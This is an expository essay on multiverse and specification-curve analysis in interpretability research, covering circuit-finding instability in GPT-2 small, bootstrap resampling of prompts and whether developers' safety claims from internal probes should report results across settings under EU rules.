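Psychologists developed multiverse studies after Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued in 2011 that undisclosed flexibility in an analysis can make almost anything look statistically significant. In 2016, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis, in which researchers process the raw data in every reasonable way and repeat the same analysis on each resulting dataset. In 2020, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson described the specification curve, which also covers choices about the statistical model. The researcher lists the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not duplicates of one another. The researcher then plots their results, usually from lowest to highest, above a chart of the choices behind each one, and runs a joint test across all of them.

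A 2014 study reported more damage from hurricanes with feminine names than from those with masculine names. Simonsohn and colleagues found that the result was not robust when they varied which storms to include, how to measure the variables and which regression to use, as Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) recount in *Making Uncertainty Visible*. Linde and colleagues also ran 144 specifications of a study linking countries' trade with China to their news coverage of China. The estimated effect was positive in all of them, although some of the 95% intervals included zero. By contrast, *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) ran 3,072 specifications of a published study, and only six reproduced its findings.

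The share of specifications that support a claim depends on which options the researcher includes, so it is not the probability that the claim is true. It can also hide a pattern in the results. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, tested whether people with schizophrenia differ from others more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. Twelve of the 24 relevant specifications supported this. But every specification that used ordinary or rank correlation to measure connectivity supported it, and none that used partial correlation or mutual information did.

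A multiverse also cannot reveal an error that all its specifications share. In the same study, an AI agent first counted every significant result as support, including those in the wrong direction, which made support look almost universal. The automated review missed the error, and a person found it by inspecting the code and results.

### What different analysts choose

A multiverse includes only the options its designer thought of. Many-analyst studies instead give independent teams the same data and question and record what they do. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on one brain-imaging dataset. No two teams used the same workflow, and their conclusions differed substantially. In an earlier study, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and 20 of them found a significant effect. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji,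 Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios, for which 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.

Researchers often can't tell which choices cause the disagreement. When 73 teams analysed the same question about immigration policy, the factors the organisers identified explained 2.6% of the variance in results and left 95.2% unexplained. A planned multiverse study that varied only those factors might therefore have missed most of the variation.

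In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents, using three datasets and nearly 5,000 runs. The agents frequently reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Even among runs that an AI auditor judged sound, agents told to search hard for confirmation supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. The spread of results can therefore reflect what analysts hope to find as well as uncertainty about method.

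### A multiverse of circuits

The main interpretability example concerns circuits in one language model, GPT-2 small, not the geometry of activations. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal connections that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is "Anna".

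Finding a circuit involves scoring the model's 32,491 connections and keeping those that matter most. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from published code:

- the objective that guides the search (seven options)
- the way of disabling a connection, known as ablation (seven)
- the way of altering the prompt for comparison (four)
- the metric for judging a circuit (four)
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size (three)
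- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random seed, which selects the prompts (five)

Two of the ablation methods do not use an altered prompt, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and alteration rather than 28. Multiplying by the other options gives 18,480 specifications. One of the seven objectives crashed every time because of an error in the software library. Mahale did not fix the error because the library was part of what the study tested, so 15,840 specifications remained.

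Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The main version states where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements.

Mahale summarises the results with two numbers. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements. If $N$ specifications produce a statement and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$,

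$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The modal share is the share of specifications that give the most common statement, $\max_c n_c/N$. Suppose ten specifications give five "early", three "late" and two "middle". The modal share is 50%. Of the 45 possible pairs, 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%. If the split were five "early" and five "late", the modal share would still be 50%, but the flip rate would fall to 56%.

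Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, which made up 41.1% of these, placed a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, placed a sparse circuit in the late layers.

The flip rate depends on how detailed the statements are. With nine equally common statements it would be about 89%, and with two it would be 50%. Mahale's least detailed version had two possible statements and still flipped in 39.5% of pairs. Moving the boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" left the main flip rate between 70% and 77%, so the rate does not depend much on where they are set.

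### Specifications that found nothing

More than half of the specifications, 8,279, produced no circuit because no candidate passed the threshold. Only 0.3% of the specifications that used a metric called comprehensiveness failed this way, compared with 78% of those that used sufficiency. As a result, 52% of the surviving specifications use comprehensiveness, instead of the planned 25%. Mahale fixed the threshold rule in advance and disclosed this imbalance, but comprehensiveness still counts for more in the 73.2% figure than the other three metrics combined.

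Leaving out the failures also affects the totals. If "no circuit" counted as a result, it would be the most common one, at 52%. The leading statement's share would fall from 41% to 20%, and the flip rate would be about 67%. Neither way of counting is clearly right, because an analyst who found no circuit would probably try another setting rather than report nothing. Linde and colleagues recommend reporting failed specifications because researchers often switch settings after a failure without mentioning it.

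### Why fixing one choice was not enough

A natural response to these results is to standardise the choice that matters most. Mahale tested this by comparing only pairs of specifications that used the same option for one choice.

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Alteration of the prompt | 70.9% |
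| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The metric mattered most. These figures imply that pairs of analyses with different metrics gave different statements about 81% of the time. Pairs with the same metric still disagreed more than half the time, because the other six choices also varied. The seed had almost no effect, so repeating an analysis with new seeds would have made it look far more stable than it was.

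The table fixes one choice at a time, so it doesn't show the effect of fixing two together. This may matter because the interaction between the ablation method and the way the prompt was altered accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, and an analyst would have to fix both to remove it.

### Circuit size and the random baseline

The surviving circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Size results from the analyst's choices and is not itself one of them, but it has a large effect on the statement. Among circuits of the same size, the flip rate was 27.5%. It was 27.1% when the statement also omitted size and named only the early, middle or late layers.

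Circuit size also explains much of the apparent contradiction between the two most common statements. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections each (almost a third of the model's connections) led to the same statement. It must be the most common one, "early layers, distributed", because the only other statement that occurs often enough describes sparse circuits. These large circuits therefore account for about two-thirds of the "early layers, distributed" statements. An analyst who keeps 10 connections and one who keeps 10,000 could both be right, because their answers differ in level of detail.

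To see whether the circuits were more consistent than chance, Mahale compared them with random sets of connections of the same sizes.

| Circuits compared | Number of specifications | Flip rate | Flip rate for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 connections | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 connections | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 connections | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 connections | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |
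| All pairs of the same size | 7,561 | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| All pairs | 7,561 | 73.2% | 67.7% |

The real circuits look less consistent than random ones across all pairs, but they are more consistent among pairs of the same size. The comparison reverses because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 of the model's components, so it can produce only one statement. For the same reason, the perfect agreement among the largest real circuits is weak evidence that they reveal anything about the behaviour. All the disagreement between circuits of the same size occurs at sizes up to 2,000 connections, where the same-size flip rate is about 45%.

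Mahale tested whether the different circuits were equivalent descriptions of one mechanism by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. The pairs agreed on 60% of examples. Given how often each circuit was right, chance alone would produce about 59.7% agreement, so the circuits are not interchangeable.

However, the smallest circuits answered only about 51% of examples correctly, compared with 95% for the largest. Many analysts would reject a circuit that reproduces the behaviour so poorly, even if its settings were defensible. Requiring a minimum accuracy would probably lower the flip rate, because it would remove many small circuits and keep the large ones, which all lead to the same conclusion. The 73.2% flip rate is therefore best read as the disagreement among analysts who follow published settings without checking whether the circuit works. It also comes from one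 model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m but has not yet run it.

### Resampling the prompts

Even with fixed settings, the circuit found can change with the sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this with the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and searching for a circuit in each. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks.

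They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 for resampled prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased ones. For two circuits of equal size, these values correspond to sharing about 72% and 89% of their connections. Part of the difference may come from the bootstrap, because each resampled dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others.

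Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to the scores of individual connections. When they calculated these scores exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's importance typically varied between prompts by about half its average. Standard approximations increased this relative variation. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, but the final step keeps or drops each connection, so small changes in scores near the cut-off can still change the circuit.

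They also varied the settings. In one task, the instruction-tuned Llama model had to predict a year later than the one in the prompt. Six of seven settings gave circuits that reproduced the full model's behaviour about equally well, each disagreeing with it on about 20% of examples. One of these circuits had 28 connections and another had 10, but they shared only three, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.086. A third had 16 connections and an index of 0.571 with the first, which is exactly 16/28, so the first must contain all 16. A low index can therefore mean either that two circuits differ or that one is a smaller version of the other. This also applies to Mahale's finding that the median pair of circuits had an index of 0.04, since a 10-connection circuit contained in a 10,000-connection one has an index of only 0.001 with it.

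These rates should not be applied to geometry, because small fluctuations may have less effect on dimension estimates and similarity scores, which average over many points and have no step that keeps or drops connections. Researchers should still check whether specifications differ in some outcome, such as size, that makes their results hard to compare.

### A topological multiverse of trained models

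In *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations*, Wayland, Coupette and Rieck (2024) use "multiverse" to mean a set of models trained with different choices. Their method, PRESTO, projects each model's representations down to a few dimensions, computes their persistent homology and compares models by measuring distances between functions derived from it. In the main experiments, they trained 720 image models with different architectures, training settings and datasets, so the results show how training choices affect representations. An analyst-choice multiverse would instead test how conclusions about one fixed set of models change with the analysis.

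They also ran a smaller test of PRESTO's own settings on six models that turn a text into a single vector. They varied the number of texts from 1,024 to 16,384, the number of dimensions after projection from one to four, and the projection method. Larger samples gave smaller topological scores, and principal component analysis gave much smaller scores than random projection. But under both methods, the two large models scored clearly differently from the four smaller ones. With Wayland and colleagues' distance between models, the two groups separated only on technical texts and with more than two dimensions.

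The contrast between large and small models therefore held across projection methods but not across numbers of dimensions. Because the test included only two large models, the contrast may reflect something other than size, such as their wider vectors. The test used the models' final text vectors, so it did not vary the layer or token position.

### The nearest designs for language model geometry

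No published study appears to have tested every combination of the main analyst choices for the geometry of a language model's activations. The closest studies test combinations of a few choices or vary each choice separately.

Kumar and colleagues' study of arithmetic tested each question under only three specifications. Its 4,860 combinations of three models, five layers, 108 quantities and three treatments of the activations make the multiverse look larger than it is, because layers and quantities define different questions. All used one prompt format and one token position. For their strictest grade of evidence, the researchers also required a shape to remain the best fit under nine combinations of random seed and a statistical setting. This requirement is a useful filter, but shapes that pass it are stable under those two choices by construction, so their stability is not an independent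 finding of robustness.

Researchers had disagreed about whether the representations of sentences in different languages become more similar or less similar in the deeper layers of mBERT, a multilingual model. To resolve this, *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* (2021) compared combinations of pooling method and similarity measure. It favours mean pooling with CKA or a related measure, because that combination agrees best with evidence from the model's behaviour. Comparing the combinations without that evidence would have shown the disagreement but given no reason to prefer either trend.

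Holmström and colleagues changed the unit of analysis for one of their multilingual scores, mixture-model dominance. Two token-based versions gave similar results in all 21 models. When the researchers averaged the tokens in each sentence into one vector, the score fell to zero at every layer in the BLOOM, OPT and XGLM families, but peaked at 0.41 to 0.56 in the early layers of Qwen3 and SmolLM3. The effect of pooling therefore depended on the model family, and testing only one family would have given the wrong impression of some others.

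Some choices matter much less. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), TwoNN and maximum likelihood gave similar dimension estimates at every layer of six models except layer 0, where maximum likelihood gave inflated values. A claim about the middle layers would hold with either estimator, but the apparent rise in dimension from layer 0 to the next layers might not.

Khaous and Wisniewski covered more kinds of choice than any of these studies, but they worked mostly on speech models and mostly varied one choice at a time. When they varied two settings together, the distance and the number of dimensions kept for Procrustes, the effect of each depended on the other. Natarajan and colleagues used many combinations of settings to produce 2,000 deception probes, but they measured how well the probes detected deception rather than the shape of the activations.

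The amount of computation required does not explain the gap. If each of the two prompt sets in the earlier 720-specification example has 10,000 prompts, the model has to process each prompt only once. The saved vectors for all three token positions and four layers take up about 4 gigabytes if each vector has 4,096 coordinates, and the analyst can compute all 720 specifications from them.

Choosing the specifications is harder. Suppose the three normalisations are none, scaling to unit length and standardising each coordinate, and the two distances are Euclidean and cosine. Neighbour overlap is the same for unit-length scaling with either distance and for cosine distance with no normalisation. Since these three of the six combinations are equivalent, only 480 of the 720 specifications are distinct. Counting all 720 would give their shared result three times the weight of each alternative.

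## Should safety claims have to report results across settings?

A developer might release a model partly because a probe found no sign of deception in its activations. If the developer tried only one layer, one token position and one set of prompts, nobody knows whether other defensible settings would have given the same result. The case for requiring developers to report results across settings has four premises: the safety claim informs a high-stakes decision, defensible settings give different results, readers cannot see the unreported results, and reporting them is practical.

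### Testing the four premises

The first premise is false for most published claims about geometry. For example, no release decision depends on whether nouns have a higher dimension than prepositions. A simple test of whether a decision depends on a claim is whether the decision should change if the claim turned out to be false. But regulators or customers may rely on a probe result that a developer presents as a reason for confidence, even if the developer says it would have released the model anyway because of behavioural tests. A rule should therefore cover any claim that a developer offers in support of a decision.

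The second premise holds often but not always. Truth directions for affirmative and negated statements can be opposed, orthogonal or similar depending on the layer, whereas rankings of speech models changed little between large sets of vowels. A rule needs only the weaker premise that researchers can't reliably tell in advance which conclusions will hold across settings. Khaous and Wisniewski, for example, wrongly predicted which language a filter would affect most. Convention may not settle the choice of analysis either. Khaous and Wisniewski cite a 2012 survey by Carp in which almost every one of 241 brain-imaging studies used a unique analysis pipeline.

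The third premise is strongest for models with private weights, because outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis with other settings, whereas they can for Llama. Readers also tend not to think of alternatives. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people for their beliefs about a data-analysis question before and after seeing analyses by an AI agent. Some saw a single analysis with an extreme result, and others saw several analyses. Participants rarely suggested different analysis choices on their own, but they relied less on the extreme result when they saw alternatives. Showing nine analyses instead of three added little benefit. Seeing alternatives made readers more cautious, but it is unknown whether they also became more accurate, because the questions had no known right answer.

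The cost of reporting results across settings depends on which choice the analyst varies. An analyst who has saved the activations can change the distance or $k$ without running the model again, but changing the prompts or token positions may require a new run. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that extending one of their tests would take about three GPU-days, because they would have to extract representations again from 19 models in 15 languages. That is a small cost for a company that trains frontier models, but it could matter to a student. Staff time is probably the larger expense, since someone has to justify each option and investigate strange results.

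### Objections and replies

One objection is that analysts can fill a multiverse analysis with poorly justified specifications. *IPMAN* (Linde, Sun and Chan, 2026) describes a dispute over an analysis with 3.6 billion specifications, which Ganslmeier and Vlandas used to argue that findings in political science are fragile. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were poorly justified and that some violated the assumptions of regression. Removing most of the unjustified specifications made the estimates more stable.

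A developer could also pad a multiverse to make a claim look stronger. Suppose eight of ten distinct specifications support a claim. Adding 40 near-copies of one of those eight raises the claim's support from 80% to 96%. The analyst can prevent both kinds of padding by justifying every option before seeing the results and merging options that must give the same answer. An outside reviewer should also be able to add an option the developer left out.

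A second objection is that different settings may address different questions. If the last tokens of many texts and all the tokens of one text give opposite results, neither result refutes the other. That is a good reason not to pool the results, but it doesn't justify omitting one. The developer can report them separately and say which question the safety claim depends on.

Agreement can also come from a shared bias. If $\theta$ is the true value, the estimate from specification $s$ is

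$$\hat\theta_s=\theta+b+e_s$$

where $b$ is an error common to all specifications and $e_s$ is the error specific to one. The spread of results reflects only $e_s$. For example, if harmful prompts are longer than harmless ones in every prompt set, all 720 specifications could detect length and agree perfectly. Agreement therefore can't establish that a claim is true, although disagreement can show that the claim is too broad. Detecting $b$ requires a control or an outside reference, such as the vowel plane.

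Averaging creates a different problem, because several flawed analyses may outnumber one valid one. Linde, Sun and Chan warn that readers tend to treat the most common estimate as the most likely to be correct, though nothing in the method justifies this. They recommend showing which choices change the result, using a decision tree pruned to the most influential choices. If the developer has a good argument that only one setting is valid, it should exclude the others and publish the argument. It should make that argument before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to prefer the favourable setting.

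The most serious objection is that other tests may provide better evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend testing whether a behaviour depends on the part of the model that supposedly causes it. If $M$ measures the behaviour, their necessity score is

$$1-\frac{M_{\text{part removed}}}{M_{\text{original}}}$$

If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, but only 18% after an analyst removes a refusal direction, the score is 0.8, the proportional drop in the refusal rate. Similar geometry alone could not show that the direction affects refusals. But removing part of a model's representation means replacing its activations with other values, which the analyst must also choose. Setting the massive activations of Llama 3.2 3B to zero ruined its predictions, while replacing them with their averages had almost no effect. A causal test should therefore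 also report results for more than one replacement.

For a detector, performance on held-out cases matters more than geometry. A developer who claims only that a probe catches certain kinds of deception should report results on several kinds of new cases, using settings fixed in advance, but doesn't need to show that every alternative probe would have worked. Good detection on known cases isn't enough to support a claim that a model has a single deception direction, or that the model is honest when a direction is inactive. Those claims depend on how the analyst found the direction, so the developer should also report results from other ways of finding it.

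### Existing proposals

Researchers have proposed several reporting standards. They differ in what the analyst has to vary and in whether there is a pass mark.

| Proposal | What the analyst varies | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Barez and colleagues | Random seeds, settings and paraphrases | None |
| Méloux and colleagues | Samples of prompts and, ideally, settings | Average Jaccard index above 0.8 for resampled prompts |
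| Khaous and Wisniewski | The rule for including inputs | None |
| Mahale | Every combination of the declared options | A chosen level of agreement, such as 80%, 90% or 95% |

Barez and colleagues measure sensitivity to settings by dividing the range of results by their average:

$$\frac{\max_s m_s-\min_s m_s}{\bar m}$$

where $m_s$ is the result under setting $s$. This can exaggerate the problem if the claim is a comparison. Suppose one layer has an estimated dimension of 10 under one setting and 20 under another, while a second layer has 12 and 24. The sensitivity is 0.67 for each layer, but the second layer is 20% higher under both settings. Applied to the ratio between the layers, the sensitivity is 0. The formula also breaks down when the average is near zero, as it often is for cosines. Cosines of −0.1, 0 and 0.2 have a sensitivity of 9.

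Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 bootstrap resamples, describe their threshold of 0.8 as tentative, and say that researchers must disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. The disclosure recommendation applies equally well to geometry, but the bootstrap procedure does not. Drawing prompts with replacement produces copies, and in a large sample about 63% of points would have an identical copy as their nearest neighbour, at distance zero. TwoNN would then have to divide by zero. Drawing smaller samples without replacement avoids copies, but the analyst should then reduce $k$ in proportion to keep neighbourhoods at about the same scale.

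Khaous and Wisniewski's proposal is the easiest to adopt. They recommend listing every category in a comparison, reporting and varying the rule for selecting inputs, and either comparing models at matched depth or stating that the depths were not matched. For a language model, this would mean publishing the prompts. Publishing them could help attackers or let test prompts leak into training data, so a developer may have good reason to give some prompts only to a regulator or an independent evaluator.

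Mahale's proposal is a criterion for filing evidence from circuits with a regulator. The analyst declares the defensible options with citations, publishes fixed code that turns each result into a statement, and runs all the specifications. If $\pi^*$ is the share that give the most common statement and $\alpha$ is the tolerated disagreement, the evidence passes when

$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$$

With a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of specifications must agree. In Mahale's study of GPT-2 small, agreement on the main statement was only 41%. Agreement on the vaguest version, which had only two possible statements, was 73%, still below the 80% required at a tolerance of 20%.

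The criterion spares regulators from deciding which setting is correct. However, it favors vague statements, because a statement that fits every circuit will always pass. Meaningless evidence can also pass. Mahale's large random circuits all led to one statement, so they would pass at any tolerance. The protocol should therefore include a comparison with random circuits, which is not among its five steps.

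### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act does not include Mahale's criterion. Its Annex IV lists the technical documentation that providers must prepare for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, this includes the system's general logic, its key design choices, the measures that help deployers interpret its outputs, and the testing procedures, metrics and reports. The annex does not require results under alternative settings or any particular level of agreement between analyses.

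The text also does not require evidence from activations or circuits, though Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence for this documentation. A provider could plausibly describe a system's general logic through its architecture, inputs and training objective. Helping a deployer interpret an output also differs from explaining the internal mechanism that produced it. A future technical standard could add a requirement like Mahale's, since providers must list the harmonised standards they have applied.

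These duties are also not yet in force for many systems. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and simplified documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

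The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closer to a requirement. It applies to developers that sign it and covers their general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Signatories' evaluations should be free from methodological flaws that could undermine the results. Its suggestions for showing this include rerunning an evaluation under different conditions and varying individual parts of it. But the list of examples is long and also includes large samples and controls for confounding variables, so a signatory could meet the standard in other ways.

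Signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and justify their choice of methods, and the EU's AI Office can request both. The public may see much less, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their safety reports, with high-level descriptions of the results, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore learn which settings a developer used, while outside researchers could not.

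The same gap can arise in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. Suppose one states that a probe detected deception with an AUROC of 0.95. To judge that result, a reader needs to know the layer, token position and prompts, how the developer chose them, what other settings it tried, and what score a control achieved. Including many other evaluations doesn't make up for omitting these details. Reporting several probes differs from reporting one probe under several settings, because the probes may measure different things.

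### A worked example with 720 specifications

Suppose a developer claims that, at layer 16 of its model, harmful requests have a higher intrinsic dimension than harmless ones, and presents this as support for a safety monitor. The analysis has five choices:

- neighbourhood size: 16, 32, 64 or 128
- distance: Euclidean, cosine or Manhattan (the sum of the differences in each coordinate)
- normalisation: none, scaling to unit length or standardising each coordinate
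- token position: the first token, the last or second-to-last token of the fixed text that follows every request, or the average over the request's tokens
- prompts: three general sets, one set about chemistry, and one in which harmful requests are twice as long as harmless ones

These give 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 720 specifications. Each general set has 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests, with 200 of each kind on each of ten topics, so even the largest $k$ can stay within one topic.

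The developer first removes two options that cannot test the claim. The first token comes before the request, so its representation contains no information about the request. In the set with longer harmful requests, an apparent effect of harm could be due to length. Removing these options leaves 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432 specifications.

Next, the developer merges duplicates. Cosine distance, with either no normalisation or unit-length scaling, gives the same neighbours as Euclidean distance with unit-length scaling. Its dimension estimates are half as large for both harmful and harmless requests, so the ratio of their estimates stays the same. These three combinations therefore count as one for this claim, leaving seven combinations and 4 × 7 × 3 × 4 = 336 specifications.

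The developer then sorts the specifications into four groups by question, because averaged tokens describe something different from final tokens, and variation among chemistry requests differs from variation across many topics. The developer also separates the specifications that keep differences in vector length from those that ignore them. The invented results below show how many specifications gave a higher dimension for harmful requests.

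| Question | Ignoring vector length | Keeping vector length |
|---|---|---|
| Final tokens, general requests | 72 of 72 | 20 of 96 |
| Averaged tokens, general requests | 19 of 36 | 22 of 48 |
| Final tokens, chemistry requests | 24 of 24 | 5 of 32 |
| Averaged tokens, chemistry requests | 5 of 12 | 9 of 16 |

In the first row, 92 of 168 specifications (55%) support the claim. For final tokens, the claim holds when the analysis uses only the vectors' directions and usually fails when it also uses their lengths.

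The developer also needs a null control, because specifications that share prompts tend to agree even when there is no real effect. If all the specifications for one prompt set always agreed, the three general sets would provide only three independent results, and all 72 specifications would favour harmful requests by chance one time in eight. For the control, the developer can shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" within each topic, using the same shuffle for every specification, and recalculate all the results.

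The size of the difference is therefore more informative than the count. Suppose that in the median of the 72 specifications, harmful requests have a dimension 1.2 times as high, and 4 of 500 shuffles give a ratio at least that high. The p-value is then 5/501, or about 1%, because permutation calibration counts the real result as one of the shuffles.

A positive control checks whether the settings can detect a real difference. The developer can split the harmless requests at random and add variation in several new directions to one half, at about the scale of the distances between neighbours. If an analysis with given settings doesn't find a higher dimension in that half, those settings are not sensitive enough, and their failure to support the original claim is only weak evidence against it.

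The developer could then report: "For final tokens, the directions of harmful requests vary in more dimensions than those of harmless ones. The result usually reverses when vector length is included and does not hold for averaged tokens." Because the developer narrowed the claim after seeing the results, it should test the narrower claim on new prompts. Even if the claim holds, the developer would still need to test the monitor itself on new harmful and harmless requests to show that it works.

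### Three possible rules

A universal rule would require a full multiverse analysis for every claim about a model's internals. It would be simple to state and leave developers little room to decide which claims deserve scrutiny. But it would burden exploratory research that affects no decision. If behavioural tests were exempt, it could also discourage developers from reporting internal evidence at all. That exemption would be odd, because behavioural tests also involve analyst choices, such as how to word prompts.

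A rule could require more reporting when more depends on the safety claim. The *Code of Practice* already does something similar for serious incidents, giving signatories two days to send an initial report if their model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. For evidence from model internals, a developer might have to report a full multiverse analysis if it relies on a probe in place of another safeguard, but not if the probe is one of many monitors. The main difficulty is that developers have an incentive to describe their evidence as supplementary, so a regulator or independent evaluator should be able to challenge that classification.

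The lightest option is a short preregistered test. Before running the analysis, the developer records a few alternative settings and the result that would count against the claim. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results suggest that even three analyses can make readers more cautious. But a short test can easily miss a problem. If a fifth of the defensible settings reverse a claim, a test of three settings drawn at random would miss this 51% of the time, compared with 4% for a test of fourteen.

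Choosing the settings deliberately works better than drawing them at random. In the worked example, varying $k$ while keeping cosine distance would never have revealed the reversal for final tokens, but comparing cosine with Euclidean distance on raw vectors probably would have. A short test should therefore include at least one contrasting option for each choice that changed results in earlier studies, a second prompt set, and a null control. Preregistration limits selective reporting but does not prevent mistakes. Khaous and Wisniewski preregistered their protocol and still had to correct several defects in their analysis.

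The best rule would combine the last two options. Developers would need to run a short preregistered test for any claim about a model's internals that they offer as safety evidence, and a full multiverse analysis with controls for any claim that could change a release decision. Neither should have a universal pass mark, because the share of specifications that give the same result depends on which ones the developer includes. If results conflict across settings, the developer should narrow the claim, justify excluding the settings where it doesn't hold, or stop relying on it.
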